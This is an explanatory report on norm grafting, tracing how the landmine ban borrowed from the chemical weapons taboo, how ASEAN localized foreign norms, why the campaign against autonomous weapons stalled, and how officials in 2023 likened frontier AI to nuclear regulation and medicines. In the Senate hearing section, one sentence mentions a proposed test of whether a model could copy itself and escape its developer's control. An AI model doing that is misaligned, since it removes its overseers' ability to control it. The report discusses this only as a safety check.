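# Nuclear, biosafety and aviation precedents in the making of international norms for frontier AI

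## What is norm grafting?

Norm grafting means winning acceptance for a new norm by attaching it to one that people already accept. The term comes from international relations, where the political scientist Richard Price used it in 1998 to describe the campaign against landmines. Campaigners likened mines to chemical weapons, which most governments had already renounced. Since 2023, governments, companies and campaigners have made similar arguments about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They have likened these models to nuclear material, dangerous pathogens, aircraft and medicines, all of which already have rules that might be borrowed for AI.

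The AI summits are international meetings on the risks and uses of AI. They began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and continued in Seoul in May 2024 and in Paris in February 2025. The host government drafts a declaration and invites the other governments to sign it. The declarations create no legal obligations, but they show which wording a large group of governments would accept in public.

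### Norms and how to recognise them

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) gave the field much of its vocabulary. It defines a norm, as most scholars do, as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". In other words, a norm is a shared standard of what states, companies or people of a given kind ought to do. The "ought" separates a norm from a habit. People who break a norm meet disapproval, and people who keep it earn praise, or no reaction once everybody takes the norm for granted. A norm can be bad under this definition. Slaveholders and many non-slaveholders believed slavery was appropriate, and Finnemore and Sikkink argue that slavery would not have been possible without that belief.

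Norms cannot be observed directly, so scholars need indirect evidence of them. Finnemore and Sikkink look for justification rather than obedience. In the 1990s, for example, the United States government explained at length why it had to keep using landmines in South Korea, which it would have had no reason to do if it recognised no norm against them. This test separates the norm from the behaviour, which is necessary for studying whether the norm changed the behaviour.

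Finnemore's *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms* (2017) argues that announcing a norm does not create one. American officials had condemned commercial cyber espionage for some time, but a norm against it began to take shape only when China, Britain and other members of the G20 signed on. The paper also separates norms from principles. A principle, such as "information ought to be free", describes a goal and often leaves open who must do what to reach it, whereas a norm specifies the conduct expected of a particular kind of actor. Governments often find principles easier to agree on because a vague text exposes nobody to blame. By this reasoning, a declaration in which governments agree that AI should be safe contains a principle. It would contain a norm only if it also made clear who had to do what, and if the parties concerned shared that understanding.

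Laws and norms only partly overlap. Programmers hold strong views about what makes good software, but most of these views have no legal force. Laws on file sharing, meanwhile, have had little support from the people they apply to.

### The life cycle of a norm

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life cycle of a successful norm into three stages: emergence, cascade and internalization. Different people drive each stage, for different reasons.

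The emergence of a norm depends on norm entrepreneurs, the people, organisations or governments that campaign for it. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, saw the aftermath of the battle of Solferino in 1859 and went on to help found what became the Red Cross. The norm that medical staff and wounded soldiers count as neutral began with the campaign he and his colleagues ran. Commanders already regarded captured doctors and medical supplies as spoils of war, and the campaigners had to persuade them that sparing the wounded was compatible with winning. Entrepreneurs also need an organisation to work from, which shapes what they promote. At the World Bank, economists resisted norms about meeting basic human needs because they could not quantify many of the benefits. Finnemore observes that technology companies can be entrepreneurs too, as in cybersecurity, where they have helped to define the norms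 that apply to them.

If the entrepreneurs persuade enough governments, the norm reaches a tipping point and a cascade begins. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that tipping rarely happens before about a third of states have adopted the norm. Their main evidence is women's suffrage. Between the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848 and 1930, only twenty states gave women the vote, and none did so without strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home. About forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years, including some whose governments faced no domestic pressure. By then governments were responding to one another, because they wanted to look legitimate, to belong, and to think well of themselves.

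Tipping also depends on which states adopt the norm. Some states are critical because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. A promise to give up landmines means little from a country that never made or used any. Finnemore and Sikkink offer the one-third figure tentatively, and they say that no theory yet explains why tipping happens or predicts when it will. Scholars identify tipping points afterwards, when they already know which norms succeeded.

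Internalization is the last stage, when people stop debating the norm. Few people now debate whether women should vote, for example. Much internalization happens through professional training, which teaches doctors, soldiers or engineers what to value as well as what to do. Many norms never reach this stage, and many never even reach a tipping point.

### Which norms spread

Finnemore and Sikkink collect several hypotheses from other scholars about why some norms succeed, and present them as propositions for testing. Governments that feel insecure about their standing abroad may adopt new norms most eagerly. Norms held by countries that others regard as successful have an advantage, as do norms that are clear and specific. Wars and economic crises can discredit old ideas and leave room for new ones.

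Other hypotheses concern the content of the norm. Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink argued that campaigns spread best across cultures when they concern legal equality, or bodily harm to vulnerable people, especially where the causal chain to the injury is short. This would explain why the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage succeeded while a powerful temperance campaign, run by many of the same people, did not. Frontier AI fits this pattern badly, because the gravest harms that advocates of regulation warn about have not yet happened, and the causal chain from a model to a victim may be long and disputed. Advocates who cannot point to victims have more reason to draw support from a related norm.

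Finnemore and Sikkink discuss that help under the heading of adjacency. An adjacency claim is the argument that a new norm is close to, or follows from, an existing one. Lawyers routinely make such claims, because a legal argument persuades when it fits existing rules and precedents. The economist Robert Sugden similarly argued that the conventions most open to analogy spread best, so we should expect families of related conventions. Price describes how the association of chemical weapons with poison, which governments had long prohibited, helped sustain the prohibition on gas.

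Adjacency is rarely obvious, however, and Finnemore and Sikkink stress that the promoters of a norm must actively construct the link. For example, opponents of "female circumcision" gained little support while they used that term, because it linked the practice to male circumcision, which many societies value. The campaigners then replaced "circumcision" with "mutilation" and described the practice as "violence against women". The campaign gained supporters, since dismissing it now meant dismissing part of an established body of human rights norms.

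The new name changed what the practice was associated with, though the practice itself stayed the same. The old name had also carried an association, which worked against the campaign. Both sides of a dispute can therefore use adjacency. An opponent of a new norm can accept that the new thing resembles something familiar, but propose a more harmless comparison.

The disagreement behind these hypotheses is over whether a norm succeeds because of its content or because of its adjacency to established norms. If content decides, adjacency only helps to present norms that would have succeeded anyway. Price rejected that view in the case of chemical weapons, arguing that gas is no more terrible than weapons that escaped prohibition, so history and association must explain why it was prohibited. Finnemore and Sikkink lean towards content in the case of landmines, because the speed of the ban suggests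 to them that norms against injuring innocent bystanders have a special appeal. The landmine case cannot settle the matter, because the campaigners had the advantages of both content and adjacency.

### Price and the landmine ban

Price's 1998 article, *Reversing the Gun Sights*, describes grafting as one of several techniques campaigners used to change governments' views on landmines. They also spread information that made mines a public issue, built networks of supporters, and pressed governments to justify the weapon publicly. In Price's account, grafting combines inherited norms with deliberate persuasion. Campaigners are limited to the norms that already exist, but they choose which ones to use and argue that the new norm is connected to them.

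The inheritance in this case went back centuries. *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* (Price, 1995) traces how gas came to carry a stigma that other weapons lack. At the Hague Peace Conferences of 1899 and 1907, held to agree on laws of war, delegates adopted an article against poison with no controversy and little discussion. They also discussed a ban on shells that spread asphyxiating gas, although nobody had yet developed one. The taboo later grew stronger partly by luck. The armies of the Second World War largely refrained from using gas, for a mixture of reasons, and their restraint itself became an argument against using it. At a United States Senate hearing on Iraq in 1990, a speaker remarked that even Hitler had not used chemical weapons, meaning in battle, though no one present knew why Germany had held back.

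By the early 1990s, campaigners could draw on a strong taboo that nobody had designed for their purpose. Antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or near them, carried no such stigma, and armies around the world regarded them as ordinary equipment.

The campaigners began from the norm against harming civilians. The laws of war require soldiers to distinguish between combatants and civilians, but a buried mine cannot, and it stays active after the fighting ends. Campaigners published graphic images of the injuries, which Finnemore and Sikkink, citing Price, credit with mobilising support across borders. The claim that mines harm civilians has held up. Civilians made up some 84% of the 6,929 casualties of mines and other unexploded weapons recorded worldwide in 2025, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

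On its own, though, the norm about civilians supported restricting mines rather than banning them. If the problem with mines is that they harm civilians, a government can respond with rules about how to lay them. Governments had done so in a protocol to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The protocol, which they tightened in May 1996, left mines legal but set conditions for their use, such as marking and fencing minefields or fitting mines with a mechanism that destroys them after a time.

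The comparison with chemical weapons instead implied that governments should give up mines altogether. Armies may not use poison gas at all, even carefully or only against soldiers, because the objection is to the weapon itself. If mines belonged in the same class, no marking or fencing could make them acceptable.

Price recounts that officials from Canada, which became the leading government in the campaign, worried that this comparison would turn a humanitarian issue into a disarmament one. Humanitarian arguments concern the people a weapon injures, and they gave a say to doctors, aid workers and survivors. Defence ministries handled disarmament, as did the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where a single government can block a decision because the body works by consensus. The comparison strengthened the case for a ban, but it could also have handed the issue to the people least inclined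 to grant one.

Canada kept the negotiations outside the Geneva body. By May 1997 about 60 states, roughly a third of all states, supported a ban. France and Britain, which both produced mines, began supporting it in the middle of the year. Finnemore and Sikkink describe the support of Nelson Mandela's South Africa as very influential, especially in Africa. The United States refused to join. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa. (Finnemore and Sikkink write that 124 states ratified it that month, but ratification is a later step.) The treaty entered into force in 1999.

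### How the graft shaped the rule

The treaty forbids governments to use, produce, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines in any circumstances. Its formal title follows that of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention almost phrase for phrase, including the closing words "and on their destruction". The resemblance fits the view that the graft affected what the norm required as well as how many governments accepted it. Comparing mines to weapons that governments had already banned favoured a ban over the limits on use that a comparison to artillery, for example, would have favoured.

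The case is good but not conclusive. Drafters of disarmament treaties reuse one another's wording. A ban is also clearer than a set of conditions and easier to monitor, and the hypotheses above predict that clear norms spread better. Many campaigners had worked among mine victims and would have wanted a complete ban without the comparison, but they could use it to argue that a ban was a normal thing to ask for.

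The consequences of an absolute rule have become clearer since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* describes this as the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Ukraine has told the United Nations that it is suspending the treaty, which the treaty does not allow. A rule about how mines are used might have let these governments lay marked minefields along a border and remain members, but the treaty was modelled on the poison gas ban and prohibits mines entirely.

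Even so, 162 countries remain bound, ABC News reports, and the five that left cited the security situation in their region. Those explanations are evidence that the norm survives, though weakened, by the test that Finnemore and Sikkink applied to American mines in Korea. Another norm has also been grafted onto this one. MAG, a mine-clearing charity, says in a statement on the treaty's anniversary that the Ottawa treaty inspired the 2008 convention against cluster munitions. The prohibitions on poison, gas, mines and cluster bombs thus form a family of the kind Sugden predicted, in which each made the next easier to argue for.

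### Grafts, metaphors and copies

A norm graft identifies a norm that the audience already accepts, gives a reason to treat the new case similarly, and concludes that somebody has a duty. One might argue, for instance, that governments already accept international inspection of nuclear material because its misuse could kill people far beyond their borders, that frontier AI could do the same, and that governments should therefore accept inspection of the computing centres where companies train it. A critic can dispute each part of this argument. A loose metaphor, such as calling AI "the new electricity", offers no such argument to dispute. It conveys that AI will be everywhere, and a listener who agrees takes on no obligation.

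Copying an institution is also different from grafting a norm. A government could model an AI inspectorate on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, just because it admires the design, without believing that AI resembles a bomb. Conversely, a norm can be grafted successfully without the institution behind the older one. Landmine campaigners took the idea of a total ban from chemical weapons, but the landmine treaty has no equivalent of the permanent organisation, with its own inspectors, that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention. A network of campaign groups publishes the best-known annual account of which states comply with the landmine treaty.

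Promoters may also place a new norm inside an existing institution, which Finnemore also calls "grafting". They then don't have to set up a new body, and the norm gains some of the institution's standing, but it also takes on the institution's priorities. When governments wanted rules on the export of internet surveillance tools, they chose the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls and has its roots in Cold War security policy. Many critics have argued that the resulting rules favoured security concerns over the needs of researchers and of the professionals who respond to cyber attacks. Promoters who set up a new body avoid this problem but give up the resources and legitimacy of an established one.

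For frontier AI, the precedent is the older regime from which someone borrows a norm. The choice of precedent suggests what the new rule will require. Nuclear material suggests inspection by an international agency, and medicines suggest testing before sale. But those who adopt an outside norm usually reshape it to fit their own beliefs and institutions, which scholars call localization. Some grafts fail outright.

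### Four steps of traction

Comparisons are easy to make, so their number is a poor guide to their influence. A better guide is traction, which here means how far a single borrowed idea has moved from talk to obligation. The working scale for traction has four steps, and the landmine ban passed through all of them. This scale is separate from Finnemore and Sikkink's life cycle, which follows the spread of a norm among states.

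| Step | What counts | The landmine ban |
|---|---|---|
| Said in speeches | Officials, companies or campaigners make the comparison in public | Campaigners liken mines to chemical weapons |
| Written into a declaration | Governments or companies sign a text that contains the idea but has no legal force | Fifty governments declare in Ottawa in October 1996 that they will work towards a ban |
| Built into an institution or company practice | Somebody has a budget, a procedure or a job to carry the idea out | Several governments stop exports or destroy stocks before any treaty requires it |
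| Made a legal duty | A law or treaty in force requires it | The treaty enters into force in 1999 |

The step from a declaration to an institution matters because, Finnemore and Sikkink argue, an emerging norm must in most cases be built into specific rules and organisations before it can spread widely. These define what counts as a violation and how others should respond. For AI, this step includes company practice as well as public institutions, since companies build the models and can adopt a procedure years before any legislature acts. Voluntary standards can have real effects. Finnemore gives the example of a cybersecurity framework from NIST, the American standards agency, which many firms chose to adopt and which helped them win the trust of suppliers and governments.

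An idea need not climb the steps in order. Women had the vote by law in many countries before any intergovernmental body dealt with women's rights; the first, a commission for the Americas, dates from 1928. Ideas can also move back down, as the departures from the landmine treaty show. The top step measures obligation, not compliance. Finnemore cites Saudi Arabia's membership in the United Nations convention against discrimination against women as a warning that joining a treaty does not prove a state shares the belief written into it.

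## Why do some grafts fail?

Norm entrepreneurs can choose which existing norm to build on, but the governments they address may not accept the connection, and may reshape or reject the new norm. The political scientist Amitav Acharya argued in *How Ideas Spread* (2004) that scholars had concentrated on the campaigners who promote norms and neglected the people who receive them. His theory of localization explains why governments in the same region accept one foreign norm and reject another.

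### Localization

Acharya took the idea from historians of Southeast Asia. One of them, the Dutch economic historian Jacob van Leur, argued that local rulers had sought out Indian religious and political ideas because they were useful, whereas some others had supposed that these ideas arrived through conquest or trade. The rulers adopted the Hindu idea of a universal sovereign, which was missing from local religion, because it raised a king's standing. They also kept their older belief that a leader's power came from an innate spiritual energy.

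Acharya distinguishes localization from grafting and framing. Framing means choosing words that name and dramatise a problem. Opponents of apartheid, for example, presented it to Americans in the terms of their own civil rights debate. Acharya regards grafting and framing as ways that people, usually outsiders, present a norm. Localization may begin with grafting or framing, but local people then change the norm itself. They "prune" the parts that do not fit, and they may adjust some of their own practices to suit the rest.

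He gives four conditions for this to happen. Some existing local norms must still be strong, while others have lost credibility or are inadequate for a new problem. Credible local people must promote the foreign norm, and their peers must not see them as agents of outsiders. The norm must have something local to attach to, so that it adds to the existing order instead of replacing it. Finally, adopting the norm should bring the adopters' own ideas some recognition abroad.

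### Two proposals to ASEAN

Acharya tested the theory on two proposals put to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) in the 1990s. The first came from Soviet, Canadian and Australian leaders, who wanted an Asian version of the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe. It rested on the European idea of "common security", which holds that rivals should seek security together rather than through opposing alliances. ASEAN governments, which preferred informal cooperation, distrusted the plan because the European body relied on binding obligations and intrusive inspections.

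A network of research institutes from ASEAN countries then took up the idea. In discussions with Western scholars, its members removed the legal obligations and the link between security and domestic politics, but kept the principle that rivals should belong to the same body. The result was the ASEAN Regional Forum, which first met in 1994 and included China, Russia and the United States. Its measures were voluntary and it had no secretariat. The new norm displaced an older ASEAN policy of excluding outside powers from the region, but ASEAN's members were already divided over that policy.

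The second proposal followed the Asian financial crisis of 1997. Surin Pitsuwan, the Thai foreign minister, suggested that ASEAN members should comment openly on one another's domestic affairs when these affected their neighbours. He drew on Western ideas about human rights and humanitarian intervention but pruned them heavily. His version involved no sanctions or coercion, and his officials replaced "constructive intervention" with the milder "flexible engagement".

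The other members still rejected it. Non-interference was their most important shared norm, and Singapore's foreign minister credited it with preventing war between them. Only two prominent local figures supported the proposal, Pitsuwan and the Malaysian politician Anwar Ibrahim, and their peers saw them as promoting a Western agenda. Pitsuwan dropped the term in July 1998. ASEAN later created a ministerial group to handle crises but instructed it to stay out of members' internal affairs.

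Power alone does not explain these results. The security forum succeeded although the United States at first opposed it, and flexible engagement failed although it was closer to what American and European governments wanted. The comparison is less useful for ranking Acharya's four conditions, because all of them favoured the forum and none favoured flexible engagement. It does suggest that pruning a norm is not enough when the norm still threatens something its intended adopters value more.

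### The campaign against autonomous weapons

The closest case in AI concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, launched publicly in 2013 and called for a pre-emptive ban on developing, producing or using such weapons. Several of its organisers had worked on the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions.

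Governments banned landmines after the weapons had already injured many thousands of people. Campaigners who wanted to ban weapons that were mostly still in development needed another precedent, and they found it in blinding lasers. In October 1995 governments agreed to a protocol prohibiting laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness. The protocol is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which had produced only weak limits on mines.

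Campaigners make a good case for the laser ban as a precedent. The ban shows that governments can prohibit a weapon before armies use it widely, so a lack of victims is no reason to wait. It also shows that the CCW can produce a ban even though its members decide by consensus. The United States at first opposed the laser ban but became a leading supporter.

In *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, Rosert and Sauer (2020) nevertheless concluded that the campaign had copied earlier successes too closely. Sauer belongs to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a founding member of the campaign, so the criticism comes from a supporter. The article compares the three campaigns by issue (what the weapon is and how campaigners describe it), actor (who supports the ban) and institution (where governments negotiate).

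| | Blinding lasers | Landmines | Autonomous weapons, as of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | A single injury that people already know and dread | Photographs and hospital data on lost limbs | No typical injury, no images of victims and no agreed definition |
| Actor | Sweden and France lead, and the Red Cross persuades governments through expert meetings | More than a thousand organisations, with Canada in the lead | 160 organisations and 30 supportive states, but no leading government |
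| Institution | Negotiators reach agreement within the CCW | Talks move outside the United Nations, where a two-thirds majority can decide | Talks continue in the CCW, where one state can block a decision |

Rosert and Sauer thought that raising awareness, supplying expertise and building coalitions worked as well for this campaign as for the others. The main difficulty was the issue itself, because autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, in varying degrees. A drone that picks its own targets may look exactly like one under remote control. A ban has to separate forbidden weapons from permitted ones, which is fairly easy for landmines but very hard for software that an operator can switch on or off.

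The legal argument against landmines also transferred badly to autonomous weapons. Campaigners reused the claim that the weapon cannot tell soldiers from civilians. That limit is permanent for mines, but better sensors and software may one day let autonomous weapons distinguish between people as well as a remote operator does. Even opponents of these weapons accept that some uses could be lawful. Their more basic objection is that the weapons operate without meaningful human control. No binding rule in the laws of war yet requires such control, so campaigners were trying to graft their norm onto a principle that was itself still new.

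The name "killer robots" attracted attention, but it also made the subject sound like science fiction and helped opponents dismiss the talks as premature. Lasers had faced the same problem in the 1970s, when diplomats discussed them as one of several future weapons and napalm, which had already burned people, seemed more urgent. The second attempt dealt with lasers alone and concentrated on blindness. By then the technology had advanced and, according to the article, some versions had reached the battlefield, so the ban was less pre-emptive than campaigners suggest when they cite it.

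The laser ban was also narrow. France and Germany wanted to prohibit blinding as a method of warfare, but the United States secured a text that covers only weapons designed to blind. Armies kept their lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs. A ban on autonomous weapons would require them to give up much more, because autonomy has uses across their whole arsenal.

Rosert and Sauer recommended three changes. Campaigners should argue that letting a machine decide to kill someone violates human dignity, since better technology would not remove that objection. They should ask for a duty to keep weapons under human control, which avoids having to define a forbidden class of weapon. And they should press the CCW to vote by majority, since the treaty does not require its traditional consensus rule. The advice is sensible, but three cases cannot show that it would work. Rosert and Sauer acknowledge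 that their comparison cannot rank the factors or identify a combination that guarantees success.

### Too much alarm?

Solovyeva and Hynek offered a harsher explanation in *When stigmatization does not work* (*AI & Society*, 2023). The article builds on the theory of securitization, the process of presenting an issue as an existential threat that justifies emergency measures. Solovyeva and Hynek accuse the campaign and its allies of "over-securitization", meaning that they make a problem appear far more urgent than a debate among experts would suggest. They describe two mechanisms, which they call hybridization and grafting.

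Hybridization is the merging of campaigners, scientists, companies, officials and journalists into one loose movement. It brought the campaign on autonomous weapons more supporters but weakened its control over its message. Allies disagreed about whether these weapons already existed or were a future danger, whether the definition included systems that attack only objects such as radars, and whether the weapons had to use AI.

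Governments made use of the confusion. In 2018 China told the CCW's expert group that autonomous weapons still lacked a clear and agreed definition. A year earlier, Russia had acknowledged that preventive bans had precedents, but argued that autonomous weapons were a far broader and more complex class and that no working examples existed. Russia's argument directly answered the laser precedent and concerned the same weakness that Rosert and Sauer had found.

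Solovyeva and Hynek use "grafting" more loosely than Price did. Supporters of a ban connected autonomous weapons to the laws of war, but also to weapons of mass destruction, racial and gender bias in software, and the general fear that AI might turn on humanity. Newspapers added pictures from the *Terminator* films. These associations deepened the alarm and made it less clear what governments should prohibit. In 2020 Christopher Ford, an American arms control official, ridiculed the imagery of "Skynet", the computer system that attacks humanity in the films. He said that anyone would oppose such machines, but nobody was on an inexorable path to building them.

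The *Terminator* comparison is a metaphor rather than a norm graft, and the campaign was not wholly responsible for it. The campaign's 2013 founding statement quoted the roboticist Noel Sharkey saying that killer robots were not like the Terminator. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who supports a ban, asked journalists to stop using the picture and admitted he had "failed miserably".

The evidence that alarm caused the failure is thin. Solovyeva and Hynek analyse a selection of public statements, with no calmer campaign on the same subject for comparison. China and Russia might have found other objections even if the definitions had been perfect. The wording also seems to matter little to the public. In an American survey reported on Duck of Minerva, a blog about world politics, 500 people answered a question about "autonomous weapons" and another 500 answered one about "killer robots".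 Their answers differed by an amount within the margin of error, and a majority in both groups opposed the weapons. Diplomats may be more sensitive to definitions than survey respondents, so the argument about vagueness is more convincing than the one about alarm.

### Where the talks stood in late 2026

The campaign has since moved towards what Rosert and Sauer advised. According to Digital Watch's *Stop Killer Robots*, it now demands a treaty that combines prohibitions with regulations. The treaty would ban systems that do not allow meaningful human control and all systems that use sensors to target people. Other autonomous weapons would remain legal, with rules to keep them under human control in practice.

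Support for a legally binding agreement has also grown. Midway through the CCW's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). That is about half the world's states, and more than three times the 30 that supported the campaign in 2020. Before the conference, Brazil and six other countries had proposed opening negotiations on binding rules.

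António Guterres, the United Nations Secretary-General, had wanted negotiations on a treaty to begin by the end of 2026. After a week of talks, the UN conference on "killer robots" agreed on 21 November only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment that it would be binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Campaigners called the result a "watered-down mandate". The conference chair, Julien Thöni, presented it more favourably, telling reporters that the 128 participating states would start drafting an international instrument, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026).

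Accounts differ slightly on who was responsible. Stanciuc wrote in *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (2026) that Russia had blocked formal negotiations, while JURIST blamed both Russia and the United States in *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

These events make it harder to blame the campaign's language for the lack of a treaty. Support more than tripled while the campaign kept its name, and by then it had changed its demand. The remaining opposition comes mainly from military powers that are developing the weapons, and the consensus rule lets any one of them block an agreement. The proposed norm has passed Finnemore and Sikkink's rough threshold of a third of states but lacks support from the states they would call critical. The same institution was able to adopt the laser protocol because the United States changed its position.

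Supporters could still leave the CCW, as the landmine campaigners did. Russia and the United States would probably stay out of the resulting treaty, but it might still influence them, since Rosert and Sauer cite research finding that states outside the landmine treaty often comply with it. However, militaries increasingly value autonomous weapons, whereas landmines had already lost much of their military reputation by 1997.

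### Conditions for a successful graft

Four conditions follow from these cases, and any precedent proposed for AI can be checked against them. Meeting them improves a graft's chances but doesn't guarantee success, because states essential to the norm may refuse it for their own reasons.

- The rule has a clear object. Rosert and Sauer support this with the contrast between landmines, which anyone can recognise, and autonomy, which is a changeable function of many weapons. Solovyeva and Hynek show how governments exploit the lack of a definition.
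- The harm is visible, or at least easy to imagine. Rosert and Sauer support this too. Mines had photographed victims, and lasers threatened an injury that everyone understood.
- The new norm fits the law and institutions that its adopters already have. This is the main lesson of Acharya, whose ASEAN governments accepted a security forum on their own terms and rejected a challenge to non-interference. Rosert and Sauer make a similar point about the laws of war, which do not yet expressly require human control.
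- The adopters respect the precedent itself. Acharya notes that opponents of apartheid could appeal to an established norm against racism, while campaigners for human rights in Burma had no comparable norm to invoke within ASEAN.

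## Who compared frontier AI with older dangers, and why?

Comparisons between frontier AI and older dangers became common in politics over a few weeks in May and June 2023. Senators, company executives, scientists and the head of the United Nations all made them, and most compared AI to something nuclear. Some used the comparison to say how seriously governments should take AI. Others used it to argue that control is possible, because governments had managed a dangerous technology before. The comparison could also supply a design for a new law or institution.

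Each use needs different evidence. Anyone who ranks AI beside nuclear war has to show that the harm could be comparable. Anyone who cites an older regime to argue that control is possible has to show that the regime worked, and that AI is similar in the ways that made the regime work. A design may be worth copying even when the harms differ greatly, so someone who thinks AI is far less dangerous than a bomb may still want companies to test it as they test medicines. Of the three uses, only copying a design sets out who must do what, which a norm graft has to do.

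### The Senate hearing of May 2023

On 16 May 2023, a US Senate subcommittee questioned three witnesses about rules for AI. They were Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which had released ChatGPT about six months earlier; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had founded AI companies and was a well-known critic of current AI systems. Many of the comparisons between AI and older dangers in Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) come from the senators.

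| Speaker | Comparison | What the speaker drew from it |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Josh Hawley | The printing press or the atom bomb | An open question about which of them AI will resemble |
| Senator Lindsey Graham | Nuclear power plants | An agency that can grant a licence and take it away |
| Senator Peter Welch | Nuclear reactors, railways and Wall Street | A new commission, since Congress cannot keep up with technology |
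| Senator Cory Booker | Cars | Specialised agencies, as with road safety and emissions |
| Senator Christopher Coons | The United Nations climate panel | A shared scientific account of what is happening |
| Gary Marcus | Medicines, and the physics laboratory CERN | A safety review before wide release, and a neutral international research body |
| Sam Altman | The IAEA | Proof that countries can agree on worldwide standards |

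Hawley said that nobody in the room knew the answer to his question, so he did not rank AI beside the bomb. Graham discussed the bomb too, but moved on to nuclear power. Building a nuclear power plant in the United States requires a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and Graham wanted a similar agency for AI. Altman agreed, and when Welch repeated the point later, Altman called it "a great analogy". Graham and Welch were borrowing the agency's design, which does not depend on whether a faulty AI model could do as much damage as a faulty reactor.

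Altman cited the IAEA to show that control is possible. He admitted that a call for global rules "sounds naive", but said "We've done it before with the IAEA." He thought it could work again because advanced models need specialised chips that are in limited supply, and because the United States has power over the companies involved. Senator Dick Durbin had just set the nuclear examples aside, saying that the American government was involved in nuclear research "from day one", whereas AI could reach Americans from companies outside US jurisdiction.

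Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses for specific rules. Altman proposed an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", tests that a model must pass before release, and audits by independent experts. One test would check whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control.

Licensing would have cost OpenAI money and given an agency the power to shut it down, but it might also have benefited a company that was already ahead. Altman wanted regulatory pressure on OpenAI, Google and a few other leaders, but not on start-ups and open-source developers. He told the senators that he held no equity in OpenAI, though GeekWire (2023) reported that Microsoft's stake in the company also came up. Marcus warned that heavy rules might keep out small competitors, an objection that opponents of licensing later argued much more forcefully.

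Marcus wanted "a safety review like we used with the FDA", the agency that approves medicines in the United States. A company would have to show that a model's benefits outweighed its harms before offering it to, say, a hundred million people. He also suggested an international body for AI safety research, like CERN, the European physics laboratory. Both designs would have given independent scientists such as Marcus access to models that companies kept private.

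Montgomery preferred a more harmless comparison, saying that "AI is just a tool" and that Congress should regulate particular uses of it. She saw no need for a new agency, but allowed that some AI tools might need a licence. Her approach would have left IBM largely free to build models as it liked, with rules applying to risky uses.

The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, favoured regulation and was open to a new agency, but he had doubts about the older ones. "For every success story in government regulation, you can think of five failures", he said, and he named the FDA and the IAEA, two of the main precedents, as agencies that had had failures. He expected companies to "run circles around" any regulator that lacked money and scientific expertise.

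### OpenAI's post and the extinction statement

Six days after the hearing, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever set out their proposal in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They used "superintelligence" to mean future systems "dramatically more capable" than artificial general intelligence, which is roughly AI that can match people at most mental work.

The post combines all three uses. Altman and his colleagues ranked the danger by predicting that superintelligence would be "more powerful than other technologies humanity has had to contend with". They named nuclear energy and synthetic biology, the engineering of living organisms, as earlier technologies that posed a possible existential risk. They took their design for oversight from nuclear regulation, writing that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" to inspect systems, require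 audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict how companies release their models. They argued that this was possible because an agency could track computing power and energy use.

They expected the plan to start with voluntary steps by companies, followed by national rules. The agency would cover only projects above a certain threshold of capability or computing power. Projects below it would need no licences or audits, which they called "burdensome". They thought the risks of 2023's AI systems were "commensurate with other Internet technologies". Altman had already told the Senate that licensing was meant for systems more powerful than those available at the time.

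OpenAI's existing products would therefore have escaped the regime that its leaders proposed, and the company would have accepted inspection only if it succeeded in building superintelligence. The IAEA precedent also suited a company that intended to keep developing AI, because the agency's checks leave countries free to use nuclear energy. A comparison with poison gas, like the one landmine campaigners used, would have implied that nobody should build superintelligence. Altman and his colleagues rejected that option, arguing that stopping superintelligence would take "something like a global surveillance regime".

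On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a single sentence about the risk of extinction from AI. The signatories wanted governments to treat this risk as "a global priority", alongside other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it (Roose, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, 2023). They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award for computer science, as well as Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

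The statement ranks a danger but doesn't propose an institution or say who should reduce the risk or how, so in Finnemore's terms it is a principle and not a norm. Even the ranking is loose, since the statement says only that the risk deserves priority alongside nuclear war, although the press release's headline put it "on Scale with Nuclear War". This vagueness made the statement easier to sign, because people who disagreed about licences or inspections could still agree that the matter was urgent. According to the preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers wanted to make such concerns easier to voice and to "open up discussion".

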